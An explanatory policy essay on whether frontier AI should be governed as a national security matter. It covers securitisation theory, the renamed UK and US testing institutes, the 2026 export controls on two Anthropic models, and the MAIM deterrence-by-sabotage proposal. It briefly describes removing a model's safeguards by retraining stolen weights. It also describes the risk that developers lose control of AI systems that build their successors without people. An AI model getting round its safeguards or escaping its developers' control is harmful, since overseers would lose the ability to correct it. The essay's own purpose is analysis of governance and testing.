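# Whether advanced AI should be treated as a national security matter, and what that means for capability testing

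## What it means to treat AI as a national security matter

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A handful of private companies build them, mostly for commercial customers. Some of their capabilities also matter to armies, spies and criminals, and governments have begun to treat the models partly as a national security matter. Some people think security agencies should take the lead because they exist to meet this kind of threat. Others want frontier AI to remain mainly under civilian policy, like medicines and aircraft. Still others see advanced AI as a danger to every state, which no state can escape by getting ahead of the others.

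Officials usually face this disagreement as a practical problem. For example, a company may tell the government that its new model can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. The same model could help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it. Officials then have to consider who will test the model, who will see the results, and who will decide who may use it.

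The United States faced a problem of this kind in 2026 with Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in Transformer, the Commerce Department formally imposed the export controls that blocked the models, but the decision came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government's testing centre, a small civilian office, seems to have examined the model days before it went offline, with little effect on what happened next. In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, so the public did not see the results.

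### The tests and the agencies

Capability testing measures what a model can do, including on dangerous tasks, which may be far more than it does for ordinary users. To get a good result, testers need better tools, better prompts and repeated attempts, a process specialists call elicitation. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access rules that keep users from a model's dangerous capabilities, but they can also hide those capabilities from testers. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from the US agency NIST, notes that developers frequently hand over models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

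Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with only the other resources available. A model that recites a procedure anyone could find in a library has shown a capability but given little uplift. Uplift also depends on the person, since a model that doesn't help a trained chemist may help a beginner a good deal.

Two of the public bodies involved are civilian testing centres. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to the British science and technology ministry. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI. Neither centre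 has regulatory powers. Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's. The US National Security Agency (NSA), by contrast, gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

International relations scholars use "securitisation" for the process by which an issue comes to count as a security matter that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its best-known statement in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and the group around them is known as the Copenhagen School.

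Suppose a minister tells parliament that AI-driven cyberattacks could bring down the national grid and the country with it. In securitisation theory, the minister is the securitising actor, the country is the referent object (the valued thing that needs protection), and the attacks are the existential threat. This statement is only a securitising move. Buzan and his co-authors insisted that an issue is securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Acceptance allows the government to do things that ordinary politics would forbid or slow down, such as working in secret or banning a product without the usual consultation.

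The theory treats the minister's statement as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action as well as describing something. E-International Relations' introductory text *Securitisation Theory* repeats the 1998 book's examples of making a promise and naming a ship. On this view, calling AI a security threat starts to change who has authority over it.

Securitisation theory explains how people came to treat a danger as a security matter. It does not establish whether that danger is grave, trivial or imaginary. Both sides of the argument about AI can therefore use the theory, but it cannot settle the argument for either. For example, showing that officials have securitised frontier models does not prove that they were wrong to do so.

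The theory's weak point is its account of the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, collects complaints that the Copenhagen School never specified who the audience is or what counts as acceptance. In one case from the review, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public before the 2003 invasion of Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. With AI, the possible audiences include legislators, company engineers, allied governments and voters, and a government may need to persuade only one of them.

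Later scholars, including Balzacq and colleagues (2010), also argued that speech acts alone do not explain how security operates, and that researchers must look at everyday practices and the technical and material conditions behind them. An issue can become a security matter because of who attends the meetings, which computers hold the data and who has clearance to read the report. In frontier AI, for example, the testing agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 allow for work in classified environments and bring in evaluators from across government. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified threshold of cyber capability to determine which models it covers. Such arrangements can shift authority over a technology without anyone declaring an existential threat.

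### From an export rule to a Manhattan Project

The original theory drew a sharp line between normal politics and the exception, but governments seldom keep to it. Scholars have objected that liberal democracies do not always adopt exceptional policies when they address a threat, as Floyd notes in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*. It makes more sense to ask how far an issue has moved from normal politics toward the exception.

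Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, places technologies on a scale. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, is at one end with aircraft carriers. Energy production is somewhere in the middle, and computers and the internet, which are strategically vital but largely in private hands, are at the other end. In his account, AI moves along the scale whenever decisions about its development or use pass from civilian and commercial circles to the national security world. Writing early in the second Trump administration, Leicht saw little sign of this happening in the United States. The export controls on Mythos and Fable have since made that judgement out of date, although they fit his scale awkwardly because the people who reportedly fought over the decision were not only national security officials but also the treasury secretary and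 several business leaders.

Official documents also vary in how strongly they present AI as a security matter. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded twenty-five American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They separated talk of threats, which names an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, from talk of risks, which calls for precaution and steady management. Both differ from normal politics, where people trade one good against another. President Biden's 2023 executive order leaned heavily towards risk, with passages about regulation making up 20.32% of the codings and passages about militarisation 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation made up 3.34% and militarisation 10.67%, and the report mentioned China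 696 times. The two documents had very different purposes, and word counts don't measure whether anyone was persuaded, but the comparison does show that the government never had a single view of AI as a security matter.

The proposed measures vary just as widely. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard the Biden order's requirement that developers report on training and test results as normal politics, since drug makers and airlines face similar rules. They think that registering and monitoring every AI system above some level of capability would require securitisation first. Export controls on chips or models fall somewhere between ordinary trade policy and emergency action. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further in 2024, when it proposed to Congress a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches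 or exceeds people across many different fields. The most extreme measure is mass surveillance to stop anyone developing destructive technology. A person who supports "treating AI as a national security matter" could have any of these in mind.

### When people accept a security claim about AI

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, offers an account of when such claims are likely to succeed. He distinguishes commercial, public-facing AI from AI that states build for defence and intelligence, and asks what allows a government to move AI from the first category to the second.

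Three conditions affect whether people accept AI as a security matter. The first is the direction of the technology. The security claim becomes more plausible as AI comes closer to giving a decisive military advantage, for instance through unstoppable cyber operations, whatever people's everyday experience of chatbots. The second is institutional access. Security agencies can classify information and limit who works on a project, which lets them decide whose account of the technology prevails. The third is the geopolitical climate. Rivalry with China prepared American audiences to accept the chip export controls of October 2022, which Max counts as a successful securitisation. European firms with good experience of Chinese markets have proved harder to convince.

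These conditions rest on a theory from social psychology that people think concretely about what is near to them and abstractly about what is far away. An engineer who works with a model every day knows its particular faults and can weigh them against a minister's warning. Hardly anyone has handled a rival's secret military system, so few people dispute an alarming account of it. A government can therefore affect the condition about access. If it places AI work under security restrictions, it shuts out people who might have disputed its claims, which makes its next claim easier to make.

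Max's argument is conceptual, and he calls for empirical work to test it, including whether psychological distance changes how people judge AI's risks. One existing finding fits poorly with his argument. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most of the technical and scientific texts in their sample presented AI as a danger to humanity as a whole, a pattern that scholars call macrosecuritisation. If familiarity with the technology made people resist talk of catastrophe, technical and scientific writers should be among the least likely to present AI this way. Perhaps familiarity makes experts sceptical of stories about foreign enemies without reducing their fears about AI itself. That would support part of Max's theory, but nobody seems to have tested it.

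### Four claims that often merge

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from running together claims that need separate arguments:

- AI affects national security.
- Security agencies should know what frontier models can do.
- Security agencies should control how frontier models are tested and used.
- The state should win a race in AI against its rivals.

That AI affects national security is an empirical claim, and it is hard to deny once a model can help someone attack a power station. But energy supply, microelectronics and the internet also affect national security, and civilians run most of them.

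The claim that agencies should know about the models requires a further premise. Agencies may have secret knowledge of weapons or enemy methods that is needed to interpret a test, or they may need early warning to protect public systems. Both premises are plausible, but they are also compatible with having a civilian body run the tests and share what it finds.

Giving security agencies control requires much more justification. Supporters must show that these agencies would make better or faster decisions than a civilian regulator, and that the gain outweighs the loss of outside scrutiny. Someone can consistently want the NSA to read every test report but oppose letting it decide which companies may buy the model.

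The race is a separate matter because it depends on believing that a lead in AI would be large and lasting, and that rivals will not agree to limits. A government might take strict control of frontier models to slow their development, or it might try to win the race while keeping security agencies at a distance. Leicht suggests the second approach when he credits America's lead to commercial competition and private money, which a security takeover could stifle.

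The distinctions matter in practice because states with different policies would all say they were acting for national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a state which makes its developers build in safeguards against biological weapons, purely to protect itself, also makes other states safer. A state that aims above all to beat a rival may take less care and find agreements harder to reach.

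### How two institutes lost the word "safety"

The British and American testing centres both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and officials mixed the four claims when explaining why.

The first change came in Britain, where Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", and his written statement to Parliament (2025) said the new name better matched priorities the team had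 always had.

Kyle's letter (2025) to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, gave further reasons for the change. He wrote that it brought the institute into line with what the public expected of it, and that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous eighteen months. He added that risks might come from the models themselves and not only from people misusing them, so a concern that many would call "safety" remained after the word was dropped.

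The claim of continuity is only partly convincing, because the institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and the government stressed its ties to defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. Still, the securitisation was mild, because the institute stayed in a civilian ministry and the announcement contained no emergency powers. Of the four claims, Britain had accepted that AI affects national security and that the agencies should know about it.

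The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025, for almost the opposite reasons. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. Carvao (2025) read the change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

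The centre's list of tasks only partly supports him. CAISI was to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, much the same dangers that Kyle had named four months earlier. But it was also to assess foreign systems and the state of international competition, guard against burdensome foreign regulation and help secure American dominance of AI standards. Lutnick had rejected national security as a reason to restrain companies, but he accepted it as a reason to beat other countries and left the tests with a civilian standards body.

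That separation has since become less clear, because a security official now coordinates federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. CNA reported that President Trump gave this task to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, when he made him his "AI czar" in October 2026.

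## The case for treating frontier AI as a national security matter

People who want security agencies to take a large role in frontier AI make four arguments. Advanced AI may decide which states hold the military and intelligence advantage. Foreign spies want to steal the models, and companies cannot stop them on their own. Officials with security clearances know things about weapons and enemies that outside testers don't. Only a state can deter another state. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and they do not all lead to the same policy.

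### Military and intelligence advantage

AI could change what armies and intelligence services can do, and nobody knows how quickly. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, pointed to AI systems that can find thousands of software flaws in infrastructure previously thought secure. He expects AI to speed up weapons research with little or no human involvement, but says this could be one year away or ten. He also expects attackers to gain more than defenders in some fields, because making a deadly virus will probably cost far less than protecting a population from it. A government that waits for certainty may therefore learn of a new capability too late to do much about it.

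Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, go much further. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that alone possessed it could invent and build new weapons faster than any rival could respond, and that this speed would matter more than any single weapon. For example, the state might develop missile defences that cancel out another country's nuclear deterrent. They think the most plausible route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and build their own successors.

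Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of this view, question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into one that a rival could never close. In 2025 they had no example of a recursion, so they relied on forecasts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who both have a commercial interest in AI. They argue more convincingly that states cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. Even a government that gives the scenario a 10% chance has good reason to watch for it.

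Mahmood reports that open-weight models take three months on average to catch up with the frontier. If so, a lead in model quality would soon disappear unless something like recursive self-improvement preserved it, which makes a race look less worthwhile. But the short gap strengthens the case for early warning, because defenders would have about three months to prepare before criminals and hostile states could run an equally capable model with no company monitoring them.

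The security case can be made from the history of technology, without assuming superintelligence. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) takes no position on whether AGI is close or how dangerous it would be. It notes that the pioneers of a technology have often failed to foresee how people would use it. Even the companies that built the first computers expected them to have very limited uses. A government that relies on AI companies to predict the hostile uses of their models could be badly surprised.

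### Stealing a model

Training a frontier model is expensive, but the resulting weights, the numbers that make up the model, fit on ordinary storage devices. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, a step Mahmood calls trivial, and ignore the rules the company set for its customers.

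*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that American AI companies have only the defences of ordinary technology firms against foreign intelligence services. It draws on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which had unusual access to the industry. The report describes attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, and a way to work out the design of a small model from the power its hardware uses. It also warns that Chinese-made parts could give spies a way in, and that American companies often have no other supplier. Arnold adds that secure data centres take years to build, while the models improve in months.

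The companies could not close the gap by spending more. A company can encrypt its files and hire guards, but it cannot check its staff against intelligence records or pursue foreign spies. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has defined a scale of security levels for AI developers. Level 5, the highest, should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Zelikow and colleagues quote RAND's judgement that reaching this level "does not seem feasible without significant government assistance".

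Arnold would regulate models according to their risk. Low-risk models would face almost no rules. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose more, carry out safety evaluations and keep their weights and new algorithms secret. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centres, vet the staff and classify both the models and the methods for building them. Arnold has written books about the harms of government secrecy and supports the transparency rules that Amodei has proposed for AI companies, but he doesn't think disclosure can stop spies.

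There is better evidence that AI companies are vulnerable to theft than that anyone has stolen a frontier model. Arnold cites the indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google, but he gives no confirmed case of a foreign intelligence service taking a frontier model's weights. Mahmood judged in May 2026 that no major AI company could keep a sophisticated state from stealing its models. That is a strong reason for the government to help protect the models, but a weak one for security agencies to test them or decide who can use them. Governments help protect banks from foreign hackers without deciding who gets a loan. The argument from theft also does not apply to open-weight models, whose developers give the weights away.

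### What testers cannot know without clearance

Security agencies have a better claim to a direct role in capability testing. To test whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to recognise which parts of an answer are correct and whether any of them solves a problem that has held back real weapons programmes. Governments keep that knowledge secret, so an outside tester might mistake a dangerous answer for a harmless one.

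The argument is weaker for biology, where much of the relevant science is public, though intelligence agencies may know what particular groups have tried and why they failed. In cybersecurity, private researchers find many of the flaws themselves, but they often don't know which ones foreign intelligence services are exploiting.

Zelikow and colleagues, writing for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, turned this argument into a programme of work. Governments had concentrated on whether private companies' products were safe. Their central claim is that a state must also learn what its enemies could do with frontier AI, including with models that no Western company would build. A hostile government could train a model on military or criminal data, and testing a commercial chatbot would reveal little about it. Companies have no commercial reason to investigate these threats, and they lack the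 classified intelligence to do it well.

Treating AI as a national security matter leads to aggressive testing. A product tester examines how a model behaves in ordinary use and how easily users can get around its safeguards, but a tester standing in for an enemy has to push the model as far as that enemy might, for instance by retraining it on secret data. Zelikow and colleagues expect this work to require models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". They call this a morally challenging necessity and compare it with vaccine research, in which scientists handle, and sometimes create, dangerous pathogens in high-security laboratories. Building such models would also teach intelligence officers what signs to look for when another country does the same. Zelikow and colleagues accept that the government would have to regulate the safety of the testing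 itself. The vaccine comparison doesn't establish whether the work would help defenders enough to justify the danger, which is an empirical question.

Their agenda leaves a large role for civilian institutes and private companies. They were reluctant to second-guess the British and American decisions to put civilian institutes in the lead, with links to defence and intelligence agencies, and they did not want the body that assesses threats to regulate the industry. They expected private companies to do most of the work, because public institutions could not match their money and staff. They wanted a defensive "base camp" at once, but treated the "summit" of AGI as a separate goal and left open whether governments should lead the effort to reach it.

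### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner had answered that question six months earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay he published after leaving OpenAI. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027. He argued that AGI systems could then do the work of AI researchers, squeeze a decade of progress into a year or less, and so produce superintelligence. He compared the resulting military advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which used far better technology to destroy much of Iraq's army while suffering few losses. He also warned that security at AI companies was so weak that China could steal the key ideas and model weights and catch up at the last moment.

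He concluded from this that a private company should not own superintelligence. He did not want a startup's chief executive to command something like a decisive weapon, and he thought that elected government and the military chain of command, whatever their faults, had better-tested checks. He expected the US government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The companies might work for the state much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without being nationalised outright. He also wanted the United States to be far enough ahead that it could slow down for safety research when it mattered.

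Critics such as Gideon Futerman see the essay as an attempt to bring about the security project it predicts. Its forecasts have a mixed record. Aschenbrenner was right that the national security state would become heavily involved, as shown by Executive Order 14409's classified threshold, NIST's agreements on classified testing and Clayton's appointment. In May, Mahmood was already describing releases of new models as national security events. If Mahmood's judgement is correct, Aschenbrenner was also right to think poorly of the companies' security, although the public cannot tell whether China obtained the secrets he expected to leak.

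His central prediction, the government project, had not come true by October 2026, though his deadline has not passed. Private companies still owned the models, raised the money and competed with one another. Despite the 2024 proposal to Congress for a new Manhattan Project, nobody had merged the companies or moved their researchers into a single secure programme. He had also emphasised officials helping the companies build superintelligence, but in the case of Mythos and Fable, officials used export controls to block models that a company had already built.

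### *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a government project of this kind would invite attack, because no great power would let a rival build something that could give it permanent dominance. They proposed a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt, a former head of Google, also co-wrote the Hoover paper, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

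The nonproliferation policy is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear weapons materials. They would also guard model weights against theft and make sure developers built in safeguards against misuse. On this view, all states share an interest in these measures, because none of them would be safe from a terrorist with a new virus.

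Competitiveness covers the economy as well as the armed forces. The United States depends on Taiwan for its most advanced chips, so a Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the supply. The strategy calls for countries to secure domestic supplies of AI chips and drones. This part resembles existing industrial policy. The deterrence proposal is much more unusual and has attracted most of the criticism.

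### How deterrence by sabotage would work

The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it sabotages a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The threat of sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who carried it out.

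Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts with each state watching the other's AI development. The easiest things to see are chip supplies, computing power and data centres, which are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Spies can also follow what leading scientists are doing. Intelligence services already spy on rivals' technology, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, so a basic form of MAIM would need no treaty.

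The clearest trigger for sabotage is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. Engineers using AI to help write code would not provoke sabotage. A recursion would give a rival reason to fear that the developer was about to dominate it, and that the developer might lose control of the result. The possible loss of control would alarm even the developer's allies.

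Under this proposal, states would increase the pressure in steps, called an escalation ladder. Suppose American agencies learn that a Chinese laboratory is preparing a recursion. They might first tell Beijing they have noticed, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers. Physical strikes come higher up the ladder. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the energy infrastructure behind frontier training among the possible targets. China would have similar options against an American laboratory.

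To keep this from becoming a war, states would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance and keep discussing which projects they could not tolerate. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival might take for a dash to superintelligence. Later, they could verify where chips were located and use AI to help inspect data centres, so they would depend less on spying. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to get through some dangerous years until states can agree on an arrangement they can verify better.

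The threat to destroy data centres predates MAIM. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, explains that his proposal assumes states can detect when AI progress reaches some level, and stop it, before anyone builds AI smarter than people. MAIM makes the same assumption, but it relies on threats between rivals, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a treaty.

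### Objections to MAIM

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) criticizes that assumption in detail. Hendrycks and Khoja credit the argument to Arnold, who also made the case for military-grade security. Hendrycks edits the magazine AI Frontiers.

Arnold mainly argues that chips and data centres may be poor guides to progress. A company can also advance through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data, and satellites can't photograph these. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and hardware than its American counterparts, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Spies would have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for them to report it. Their presence would also raise tensions,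 because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress can also help the spies' own side catch up.

A state could easily make a terrible mistake under these conditions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and respond too late. A government that is more afraid of acting too late than of making a mistake has reason to strike on weak evidence, and a rival that understands this has reason to strike even earlier.

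Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that talks and verification would reduce them. They are right that states do not need a theory to sabotage each other's weapons programmes. But MAIM is also a recommendation, and officials who see sabotage as legitimate may try it sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect norms to become more accepting of it. They also concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. This is a problem for the argument about theft, because the security that Arnold recommends would remove those hopes.

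AI also has no obvious red line. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. David Abecassis, another critic, adds that a recursion might last only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it lasting months or years, and that deterrence can work without precise limits. For example, the United States has never specified exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

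The power grid is a loose comparison, because everyone would know if it failed and the government could decide afterwards whether to retaliate. Under MAIM, officials have to judge a project before it has harmed anyone, using partial evidence about how much of its research humans still do. Companies are likely to automate their research in stages, so a rival may never see a clear start to the recursion.

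Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubted that the threat would deter a determined state. A government that gives in loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful because the threat could push such a state towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These are reasonable points, but delay and better information fall some way short of stability. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about how AI will affect deterrence.

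MAIM would also give capability tests a new diplomatic importance. A government that published evidence that one of its companies' models could do AI research unaided would be telling rivals that the trigger for sabotage was near. If it kept the result secret, rivals would have to guess, and might guess wrongly. Security agencies are used to keeping such results secret, but the more stable versions of MAIM depend on openness between rivals.

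### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Aschenbrenner's project and MAIM borrow from the history of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews forty-three works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison holds best for the size of the stakes. Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could cause harm on a global scale. Nuclear strategists' ideas about deterrence and stability also help people think about rivalry in AI, even where the details differ.

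The comparison is much weaker on ownership. Governments took control of nuclear weapons early, whereas private companies build frontier AI and sell it to the public. Nuclear weapons also serve only as weapons, while most uses of a frontier model are civilian. For this reason, the scholars in Hatz's review tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, though they see a risk of one in military AI.

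AI is also far easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. A nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to produce and give off radiation that inspectors can detect. Advanced chips are difficult to produce too, since only a few companies can make them, and several of the works that Hatz reviewed propose controlling them as governments control nuclear material. But chips are harder to detect, and once someone publishes a model's weights, controlling the chips that trained it no longer keeps others from obtaining the model. Nuclear history has no equivalent. Inspectors can also measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, while testers may have to work hard to find out what a model can do.

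Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is still useful, partly because nuclear history shows what to avoid. Some of that history also raises problems for supporters of the security approach. Toby Ord, whose work she reviews, found that Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project despite the security at Los Alamos. He concluded that a country developing powerful AI could not count on a long secret lead in which to make it safe. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's pause for safety research might be very short, and Arnold's clearances and guarded data centres would slow theft but not prevent it.

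The history of arms control gives mixed support to MAIM. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise expect vulnerability to make rivals more willing to cooperate.

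Zelikow and colleagues are more cautious. They note that the Americans and Soviets took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the 1963 test ban, and only after the worst of their confrontation had passed. They also think it is too early to divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" on the nuclear model, because the supposed haves have not yet worked out how to deal with the companies that control the technology.

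## The case for keeping frontier AI under civilian policy

Most people who want civilian policy for frontier AI accept that it affects national security, but they object to security agencies governing it on those grounds. They would rather governments regulate it as they do ordinary products. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Car makers, insurers and buyers can read the results and argue about them. A civilian policy for AI would let people argue in the same way about what a model can do and who should have it.

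### A prediction that helps to bring itself about

Leicht wrote *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in March 2025, a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared and shortly after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He observed that policy researchers were asking how security agencies should take over frontier AI and had largely stopped asking whether they should. He thought predictions of a takeover were partly responsible. When well-known people say that one is coming, other organisations rewrite their proposals in the language of security so that officials will listen. Money and staff follow, and eventually a security takeover looks like the only serious option.

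Leicht did not think a government takeover was inevitable. The atomic bomb might never have existed without government money and direction, but companies were already building advanced AI because they could sell it. The politicians closest to the industry also wanted less government spending and interference. He conceded that a shock could override these factors, and that some gains in capability would make government intervention almost necessary.

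### Who gains from the security framing

Leicht thought that several groups had reasons to predict a takeover, whether or not they believed in one. Leading AI developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, since a start-up can't easily match an established contractor's secure facilities and contacts. Companies that sell AI to the armed forces could expect multi-year contracts that would please their investors. Safety advocates could hope that Republicans, who were unlikely to regulate a commercial product, might agree to make a strategic weapon safer. Leicht also suspected that some people talked about a takeover simply to convey that AI would be very important.

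Others have since extended this criticism to the idea of a race between countries. An essay from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) suggests that American and Chinese companies are fighting for market share, and that people mistake this for a contest between their governments. It argues that the arms race metaphor harms every other country because it makes economic policy look like a choice between two sides.

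The developers' gains have been less certain than Leicht expected. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. *The battle for AI sovereignty*, published by the free-market think tank ECAEF, calls this kind of relationship the reverse of regulatory capture, because the state captures the company. Other developers kept quiet and sought their own deals with the security establishment. Close ties to the government can protect a company from competitors, but they also give officials a way to punish the company.

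Knowing who benefits from a claim does not tell us whether it is true. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could profit from the security framing and still be right about the danger. The civilian side has interests too, since a company that wants no oversight may find it convenient to warn about secrecy. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence from people outside the industry, and that evidence is harder to get once governments classify the tests.

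### What 2026 did to Leicht's forecast

Leicht judged in 2025 that the United States was barely treating AI as a national security matter. He pointed out that defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the military budget, and he could find no large government purchase of GPUs, the specialised chips used to train and run models. He also noted that President Trump talked almost entirely about civilian benefits when presenting Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI.

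The evidence on money and chips is now out of date. According to Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026), the Pentagon asked for $58.5 billion for AI in its 2027 budget, including $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". ExecutiveGov reports that the plan would pay for highly secure data centres, supercomputers and GPUs. This was only a request, but it was for the kind of purchase that Leicht could not find.

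Leicht's view of the politics has held up less well than his view of the industry. Trump put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI. Yet TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* quotes Trump still promoting AI's power to strengthen the economy and improve people's lives. The industry remains private, as Leicht expected, though companies have less freedom to release their models. Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute notes that OpenAI accepted a government-supervised release for GPT-5.6.

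It is much harder to show that predictions caused any of this. In *Cut Off*, published a year after his first essay, Leicht blamed the market and the real security implications of advanced AI. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced that Mythos was a leading model for cybersecurity and offered it only to selected companies. At that point, he wrote, even the US government did not know what it would do. By August he said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that parts of the government were "waking up to the cyber implications". This looks like the shock he had allowed for in 2025. Years of talk about a takeover may still have influenced how officials responded, for instance by making export controls seem a natural tool, but nobody has tested that.

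### The five costs

The first harm Leicht predicted was a loss of public scrutiny. A government can dismiss outside experts by saying that they don't know what the secret systems can do, and it can keep hard choices about risk away from voters by calling them security matters. Some of this has happened. The American testing centre stopped publishing its assessments, and ABC News reports that Congress began asking why in August. However, the centre is in a civilian department, and that did not protect its tests from political control. The pressure has come from the White House, not the intelligence agencies, and two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

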